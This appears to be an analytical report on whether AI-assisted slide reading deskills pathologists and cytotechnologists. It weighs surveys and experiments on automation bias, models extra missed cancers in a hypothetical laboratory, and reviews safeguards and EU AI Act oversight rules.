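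Laboratories often value AI because it makes pathologists agree more. Syrnioti and colleagues warn that some of this agreement may come from everyone following the same software. If so, a laboratory could no longer treat agreement between pathologists as a sign that each reads slides well. Syrnioti and colleagues also suggest that after prolonged use of a good tool, a pathologist may concentrate on what it highlights and overlook small features elsewhere in the tissue.

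*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* points out that most studies of AI-assisted pathologists measure gains in accuracy without checking whether the pathologists keep their own judgment when the AI is wrong. A further step would be to retest them months later without the AI. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether dependence on AI would compromise diagnostic skill, and they want continuous monitoring of laboratories that use AI.

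### What staff fear

The most widely reported figures on skill loss come from the United States and are not about reading slides. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reported that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures match those in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which Ipsos questioned 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients online in March 2026.

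The question printed with the results was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which does not specify whose skills. Patients answered it too, and 68% were concerned, presumably about other people's skills. The 77% therefore does not measure how many doctors fear for their own skills. Wolters Kluwer also sells the clinical reference UpToDate, so it benefits commercially if doctors are wary of general-purpose AI.

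For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked doctors in January and February how concerned they were that AI would lead to a loss of skills in each of three groups of people, and 1,163 answered.

| Whose skills | Doctors who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of concern |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
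| Their own | 28% |

The same survey also yields a headline figure of 88%, which counts everyone who was at least mildly concerned about skill loss.

Doctors may worry more about trainees because trainees have more to lose, or because decline is easier to imagine in someone else. The first explanation has some support, since 35% of doctors with less than ten years in practice worried about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30. The cytotechnologists in Indianapolis were poor judges of their own safe speed, so 28% could well be too low.

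These doctors most commonly used AI to summarise medical research (39%), while 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Most were not using it to look at images. Neither survey gives separate results for pathologists or covers cytotechnologists.

Surveys within pathology are less alarming. In an international survey by Sarwar and colleagues, cited by Vos and colleagues, 26% of respondents thought AI would erode pathologists' skills, 21% thought it would enhance them and 34% expected no effect. Most pathologists had little experience of AI when they made these predictions.

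Interviewees in *Pathologists’ first opinions on barriers and facilitators of computational pathology adoption*, an international study, were generally positive about AI but worried that people would lose knowledge and skill by relying on it too much. Many said they lacked experience with it, though some already used it in daily practice.

Of the 85 AI users in the survey by Ye and colleagues, 49 had come across inaccurate results, and 79 said they verified the AI's output. If they did so by reading the slide properly, they were still practising that skill. But someone who only glances at the marked cells might also call that verifying, and we can't distinguish the two from self-reports. The pathologists' main concern was the AI's accuracy.

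Cytology staff in Italy had similar worries. Giansanti, Carico and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Digital Cytology Workflow in Italy*, questioned 150 people, about a third of them laboratory technicians. Respondents were concerned about cost, reliability and colleagues' resistance to change. About 80% saw AI as complementing human work and 10% as replacing it. Respondents were recruited through professional societies, social media and former university courses, so they may be keener on new technology than the average technician.

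All these answers are opinions about AI or forecasts of its effects. No respondent reported a decline in their own skill, such as missing cancers they used to find. Even a report like that would need to be tested, because people are often wrong about their own accuracy.

### What trainees learn from routine slides

Doctors worry most about trainees, largely because beginners need experience with normal slides. A beginner who has seen hundreds of them knows how much healthy cells vary and can compare a strange cell with them. The software's gallery leaves out most ordinary cells, so a trainee who starts there may learn to tell precancer from its lookalikes without learning what a typical slide looks like or how to find the one abnormal cluster on it.

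Participants in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* said that junior pathologists gain expertise by looking at the whole slide, not only at flagged areas. One asked how pathologists would train in future if AI assessed the straightforward cases and left them "the trickiest of cases".

*How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* draws on interviews with 20 consultants and five trainees in pathology. One interviewee said that juniors work through a slide systematically, describing each layer and cell type, while experienced pathologists can recognise the overall picture. Trainees who see the AI's answer first could miss this systematic stage, which may be what builds the later ability. This account of learning is only plausible, because the interviews did not include a test of anyone's skill.

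Training programmes have so far included little about AI. Vos and colleagues found that the Dutch national residency programme mentions it only briefly, as a new development. The list of abilities that the College of American Pathologists proposed for residents in 2017 does not mention it specifically. Vos and colleagues want to add "using AI in diagnostic pathology practice" to the list, including awareness of one's own strengths and limits when working with AI. They also suggest that pathologists might need less training in microscopy as AI takes over some of the work. That would free time for other subjects, but it would also mean that residents never learn some microscopy skills, which is a form of never-skilling.

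Educators disagree about when trainees should start using AI, and the two proposals here are opinions rather than study findings. In The Pathologist's *Can We Keep Diagnostic Autonomy in an AI World?* (2026), the consultant histopathologist Amal Asar proposes waiting until about the fourth year of training, when trainees can already work independently. Gaffney and Mirza would let junior pathologists use AI on some cases while they handle a varied set of others without it, with senior colleagues reviewing their work. Waiting gives trainees time to learn to read slides without AI, but leaves them less time to learn how the software fails.

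Asar notes that qualifying exams without AI reinforce independent diagnosis, but she worries that they could become artificial hurdles if everyday work comes to depend on AI. She also describes pressures on training that are unrelated to AI. Consultants have less time to teach, and trainees may get only a month or two in some specialised areas because services have moved to larger centres. If the next generation reads slides less well, AI will be only one possible cause.

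There is even less published evidence about cytology schools. Their students face the same problem with galleries, and in Britain HPV testing has removed most of the normal slides they would once have practised on. Digital slides could make up for some of this, because a teacher can now show a whole class the same cells. In *Impact of the transition to digital pathology in a clinical setting*, 17 of 19 British histopathology trainees said that digital slides had given them greater training opportunities. The benefit they reported came from having slides on a screen and did not depend on software to pre-sort them. Fourteen trainees looked forward to using AI, and seven worried that digital pathology and AI could replace pathologists.

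The direct tests of learning with AI come from other fields. Radiology students and trainees have mostly gained from AI tutors, but software engineers did worse with AI in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that Lenharo describes. Researchers gave 52 engineers the same basic coding task, let them all search the web, and randomly chose half to have an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code.

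The engineers' result is a useful warning because they had a job to finish, like a trainee with a tray of slides, whereas an AI tutor is meant to teach. But the result covers a single task, and people learn to recognise cells by seeing many examples, which is quite different from understanding the ideas behind code.

### Is deskilling "documented" in pathology?

Casu (2026) makes a stronger claim than any of these in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, published in the magazine *The Pathologist* in April 2026. He writes that AI-induced deskilling "has been documented across radiology, colonoscopy, and computational pathology alike", but gives no source. Casu is an anaesthesiologist and the chief medical officer of Elea.ai, which develops AI software for pathology.

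Casu discusses only one pathology experiment, by Rosbach and colleagues, which measured how often experts accepted wrong estimates from an AI. He correctly calls this automation bias, but he presents the 7% rate as a share of the cases the pathologist had first judged correctly, when it is a share of all AI-assisted judgments.

His claim may come from *AI in medicine* (2026), a review by Heudel, Crochet and Filori that covers the same three fields and calls the evidence of deskilling scarce but consistent. Its abstract gives one main finding for each field:

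- In colonoscopy, it cites the fall in unaided detection among Polish endoscopists. It calls the study a randomised trial, although the researchers compared two periods in records.
- In radiology, 27 breast radiologists recalled up to 12% more healthy women when the AI gave wrong prompts.
- In computational pathology, more than 30% of participants in web-based tasks reversed a correct diagnosis after a wrong AI suggestion under time pressure.

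Only the colonoscopy study measured how people performed without the AI after they had been using it. The radiologists and pathologists made their errors while looking at the AI's advice, so those results show automation bias. The pathology finding seems to come from the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which was also web-based and used a countdown. Both percentages could be right, because a third of the participants might each have changed a few answers that together made up only 7% of all judgments.

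The review's one other example from this field is the fall in British cytology cases and the laboratory mergers that followed the move to HPV testing, which it calls structural deskilling. Trainees lost opportunities to practise, but AI was not the cause, and the review gives numbers of slides and laboratories, not measurements of how well anyone reads slides.

Other writers on pathology are more careful. Gaffney and Mirza say that excessive dependence on AI "could lead to" deskilling, and Asar calls deskilling the most likely immediate risk. Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill only in colonoscopy. On this evidence, it is reasonable to worry about deskilling in computational pathology, but nobody has yet documented it.

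## Safeguards, and when lost skill would harm patients

If readers lose some of their unaided skill, this harms patients only when somebody needs that skill. How often that happens depends on how the machine fails and on what else could catch its mistakes.

### Skills that technology replaces

The physician Robert Wachter thinks the big question about deskilling is "So what?" In Rosenbluth's *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, he points out that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without hurting anyone. Doctors in the 1700s commonly examined a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which many doctors today would struggle to do.

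*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a more recent example, which Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, gave at a conference. He used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix a complication. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, the technology has improved so much that surgeons can fix many such complications without opening the abdomen.

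Open surgery mattered less once the new tools could handle emergencies as well as routine operations. Cytology would be in the same position if another system reliably caught what an imager leaves out. But in Chehade's example, there was a long period when the tools could not yet handle both, and he doesn't say how patients fared in those years. Surgeons also often know when an operation has gone wrong, whereas nothing alerts a cytotechnologist when the imager leaves something out.

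Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from the stethoscope because people have to keep overseeing it. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can drift as conditions change. Even different overhead lighting can completely disrupt the results. "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" he asked. In a laboratory, a new stain or scanner could similarly disrupt the results.

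Ahmad is right that someone has to notice, but it need not be the person reading each slide. A laboratory could run the same set of known slides through the machine every week and check whether the scores had changed. It would then need a few experts to establish what is on those slides, but not necessarily a whole staff who can search unaided. The weekly check would catch a general drift, but not a single slide on which the machine chose the wrong fields. The laboratory would also need a source of such experts, which was Bainbridge's worry about automated plants.

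Wachter sees a danger in the current transition, because a doctor used to AI may move to a hospital that doesn't have it and would then need the old skill every day.

### A laboratory with 1,000 high-grade cases

A hypothetical example shows which of these situations matters most. A laboratory sees 1,000 high-grade cases a year over 250 working days, an average of four a day.

Suppose the machine is down for five days and staff read 20 of the abnormal cases by hand. If their unaided sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 75%, they will miss five of those cases instead of three.

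Now suppose that while the machine is running it overlooks 50 of the 1,000 cases. Reviewers used to catch 40% of these, or 20 cases, and now catch 20%, or ten. That costs ten extra misses, five times as many as the breakdowns. The two calculations are:

*extra misses when people read by hand = cases read by hand × fall in unaided sensitivity*

*extra misses when the machine overlooks cases = cases overlooked × fall in the share that reviewers catch*

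Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Situation | Calculation | Extra misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine down for 5 days | 20 × 0.10 | 2 |
| Machine down for 25 days, for instance after a cyberattack | 100 × 0.10 | 10 |
| Scanner rejects 7% of slides, so staff read them by hand | 70 × 0.10 | 7 |
| Machine overlooks 50 cases | 50 × 0.20 | 10 |
| A new stain doubles the number overlooked | 100 × 0.20 | 20 |
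| Machine overlooks 50 cases and nobody ever looks beyond its selection | 50 × 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory gives up the machine | 1,000 × 0.10 | 100 |

In Cytyc's study, the scanner could not process roughly 7% of slides. If high-grade cases are as common among those slides as among others, these routine failures do more harm than a week of breakdowns.

The row with no extra misses describes reviewers who never look beyond the machine's selection. They already miss all 50 cases the machine overlooked, however skilled they are. Maintaining their search skills would help these patients only if the laboratory also gave reviewers a reason and enough time to look at the rest of the slide.

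Fifty overlooked cases may be an overestimate. Among 691 women with CIN2+ in Manchester, reviewers found 15 lesions (about 22 per 1,000) that assisted reading had missed because the machine had not shown the abnormal cells or had cleared the slide. The true rate could be higher, since the reviewers could not check every missed slide and would not have known about lesions that both readings missed. At 22 per 1,000, halving the catch rate would mean four or five more missed cases instead of ten.

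The fall from 40% to 20% is also invented, and a fall of that size could happen without any loss of skill. In an experiment by Moher and colleagues, misplaced circles from a reliable aid made people miss more targets elsewhere in the image within a single session. If reviewers miss the ten cases for the same reason, more practice at searching slides won't help them find those cases.

Interpretation could matter more than either kind of searching. The machine shows reviewers 950 of the 1,000 cases, and if they misjudge one more in every hundred of these, they will miss nine or ten more cases. Under the disuse theory, this skill should hold up because reviewers use it on every slide. But a laboratory that monitors only searching would overlook the larger risk.

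Skilled reviewers also help the laboratory notice when the machine starts missing more cases. If the machine misses 50 cases a year and reviewers catch 40% of them, the laboratory learns of 20, and would learn of 40 if the machine's misses doubled. If reviewers catch only 20%, the count would rise from 10 to 20, and managers would need about twice as long to tell the increase from chance.

These losses do not by themselves justify removing the machine. If assisted reading found 30 cases a year that hand reading would have missed, patients would still be better off even if breakdowns and weaker reviewing caused 12 other cases to be missed. If it found fewer cases than hand reading, as in Manchester, lost skill would make the shortfall worse. A later test may also find a missed case before it becomes cancer.

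### Safeguards against following the machine

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". There is some evidence on how to reduce automation bias, but a safeguard that makes people check the machine more carefully may not preserve their ability to work without it.

**Recording one's own reading before seeing the AI's.** Casu recommends that pathologists commit to an assessment before the software reveals its result, so that they judge the AI's answer against their own reasoning instead of starting from it. He calls this "plausible" and says some groups are beginning to explore it.

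Kunar's experiments give some support to having readers search before they see the cues, since volunteers missed fewer cancers that way. But people who expect a cue later may search less thoroughly at first, so a laboratory would have to check the accuracy of the readings they record before seeing it. Without that check, recording them could become a formality.

Reading a biopsy before seeing the machine's result adds little work, because the pathologist reads the case anyway and only has to write down a result and reconsider any disagreement. In cervical screening, reading each slide first would use up all the time the machine saves. At the pace the Manchester cytoscreeners recorded, reading by hand and then with the machine would take around ten minutes a slide, longer than reading by hand alone. A gallery could instead hide its categories until the reader has judged each cell, which would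 give practice in interpreting cells but not in finding them.

Of the measures against automation bias, this one also seems most likely to preserve skill, because the reader does the whole job every time. This is an inference from how skills fade. Kunar measured how many cancers people missed while cues were available, but not how well they searched months later without them.

**Showing uncertainty.** Casu thinks software usually makes its results look more certain than they are. He wants it to show which parts of the slide led to the result and where the result is uncertain, and to label results "for review" rather than "confirmed". Readers could then spend their time on the doubtful cases. He writes that these changes can make readers materially less likely to accept results uncritically, but he cites no experiment.

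Showing the AI's uncertainty is a reasonable safeguard against wrong advice. The experts tested by Rosbach and colleagues already gave good estimates more weight than bad ones, and an accurate measure of uncertainty might help them do it better. It can't help much with omissions, because a confidence score attached to 30 selected cells gives no information about the cells left out. Drift is also a problem. Casu notes that AI can be confidently wrong about cases unlike those it learned from, and a new stain would produce such cases.

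Uncertainty scores take readers little time to use, though makers have to show that the scores are accurate. The scores don't give anyone practice at unaided reading, and readers may even get less of it if they learn to just glance at anything marked "certain".

Casu also wants pathologists to practise on cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong. In Skitka's experiment, students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed fewer wrong instructions, but overlooked as many events the machine had not flagged as before. Exercises with real slides might work better than an explanation, particularly if they include slides on which the machine left out the abnormal cells.

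### Safeguards that keep people in practice

A laboratory could pick slides at random, hide the machine's results and have someone search each whole slide manually. Random selection is essential because a reader prompted by a suspicious field gets no practice at searching unprompted.

If 1% of slides are high-grade, the invented laboratory reads 100,000 slides a year. Reviewing 5% of them by hand, in addition to the assisted reading, would take about 540 hours at 6.5 minutes each. Each of ten readers would search 500 whole slides a year, about five of them high-grade, which is decent practice at searching normal slides but very little at finding disease.

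Only two or three of the 50 cases the machine overlooks would be among the slides picked, so the reviews would directly help few patients. They are useful mainly because they keep people searching and give the laboratory a small, unbiased sample of what the machine leaves out. But they also reduce output under the American slide limits.

**Scheduled unaided sessions.** Reading without the machine for one day a month would involve about as many slides, but all at once. Rosenbluth reports Ahmad's suggestion that doctors who rely on a helper may lose the mental stamina to evaluate every image carefully. If so, a full day without the machine would exercise that stamina in a way that a few slides scattered among assisted ones would not. Readers also couldn't count on the machine to find what they missed, unless the laboratory ran it afterwards.

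Pilots already train to keep up the skills that autopilot takes over. UC San Diego Health has invested in simulation training, which doctors may use to practise procedures without AI. The main drawback of unaided sessions is that real patients may get a less accurate reading, and simulation avoids this. If hand reading finds five percentage points fewer cases, the invented laboratory would miss two or three more of the 48 cases that arrive on its 12 unaided days a year. Running the machine over the slides in the evening would recover most of these and let the readers see what they had missed.

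The Polish and Japanese doctors in the colonoscopy studies regularly worked without AI. Their unaided detection stayed steady in Japan but fell in Poland, so regular unaided work does not guarantee that performance will hold. Neither study was designed to compare doctors who had unaided sessions with doctors who had none. A large laboratory group could run this comparison fairly easily by assigning some readers to a monthly unaided session and retesting everyone after a year.

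**Inserting known abnormal slides.** Renshaw and Elsheikh propose checking human readers the way laboratories check other instruments, with samples whose answers are known. Lane notes that such "controls" are uncommon in cytopathology. Someone could instead prescreen the day's slides and use the abnormal ones as controls. The laboratory would then not need a store of old slides, which readers might recognise by their faded stain, but it would have to pay for an extra reading.

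Airport software similarly adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Laboratories that use digital slides could insert a known slide under an invented patient's name almost as easily. With glass slides, someone has to relabel them and make sure no report goes out.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 75% between one year and the next, a laboratory needs about 250 known abnormal slides each year. Ten readers could take 25 each, which is practical but only measures the group. To assess one reader, that reader would have to read all 250. The prevalence effect is a minor obstacle, since 250 extra slides would raise the share of high-grade slides from 1% to only about 1.25%.

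The laboratory can measure unaided performance by having staff read slides without the machine. It can measure the catch rate that fell from 40% to 20% in the example above by using slides on which the machine is known to leave out the abnormal cells. No other safeguard measures that rate as directly. Neither method shows much about how staff read normal slides, so the laboratory would also have to track false alarms to tell lost skill from greater reluctance to call a slide abnormal.

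**Regular unaided testing.** A test session is cheaper to organise than a year of hidden slides, and everyone can read the same slides. To detect deskilling, it would have to include subtle slides and come without notice, unlike the American proficiency test. Testing can prevent a decline only by prompting people to practise, but it still seems necessary because people don't reliably notice the decline themselves. Wachter doubts that the individual Polish doctors noticed any change in their own ability.

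Casu proposes a related check for laboratories that already use AI: tracking disagreements between person and machine and establishing who was right. This would reveal readers who increasingly defer to wrong advice. It would not reveal cases that both missed, and a reader who had come to agree with the machine on everything would produce no disagreements to study.

### What the rules require

American rules are more concrete. Cytotechnologists must pass an annual proficiency test and stay within a daily slide limit, and laboratories must recheck a random share of negative slides. Lane reports that Renshaw and Elsheikh consider these federal requirements insufficient to establish how well people interpret smears in practice. The American Society of Cytopathology task force recommended full manual review of at least 15% of slides, but a laboratory can reach 15% by counting slides on which the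 machine had already shown something suspicious.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires makers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and override or stop the system. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

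Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, requires laboratories to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor it in use. If laboratories have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, they must suspend its use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities.

Most AI for reading slides would fall under these rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical or diagnostic device containing AI counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment, as it does for the vast majority of these devices.

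But the rules don't apply to such devices yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Article 113* now sets the start date at 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market don't have to meet the new requirements unless their makers significantly change the design, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

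Organisations that use AI must already help their staff learn about it. The July amendment softened this duty. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where device law already gives equal protection.

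The oversight rule may change again before it takes effect. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with six abstentions, for a reform of medical device law that would remove overlapping AI Act requirements. The committee still wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December and would then negotiate with the member states. On 3 December the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies with a commercial interest in more testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

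Even if Article 14 survives unchanged, it may do little to preserve skill. Neither it nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how well staff work without the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the makers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. It also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

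An inspector could assess how well cytotechnologists can oversee the machine by asking how many known abnormal slides they caught when it left out the abnormal cells. The inspector would learn far more from this than from an attendance sheet for an hour's talk on automation bias, which a laboratory could file as evidence of training.
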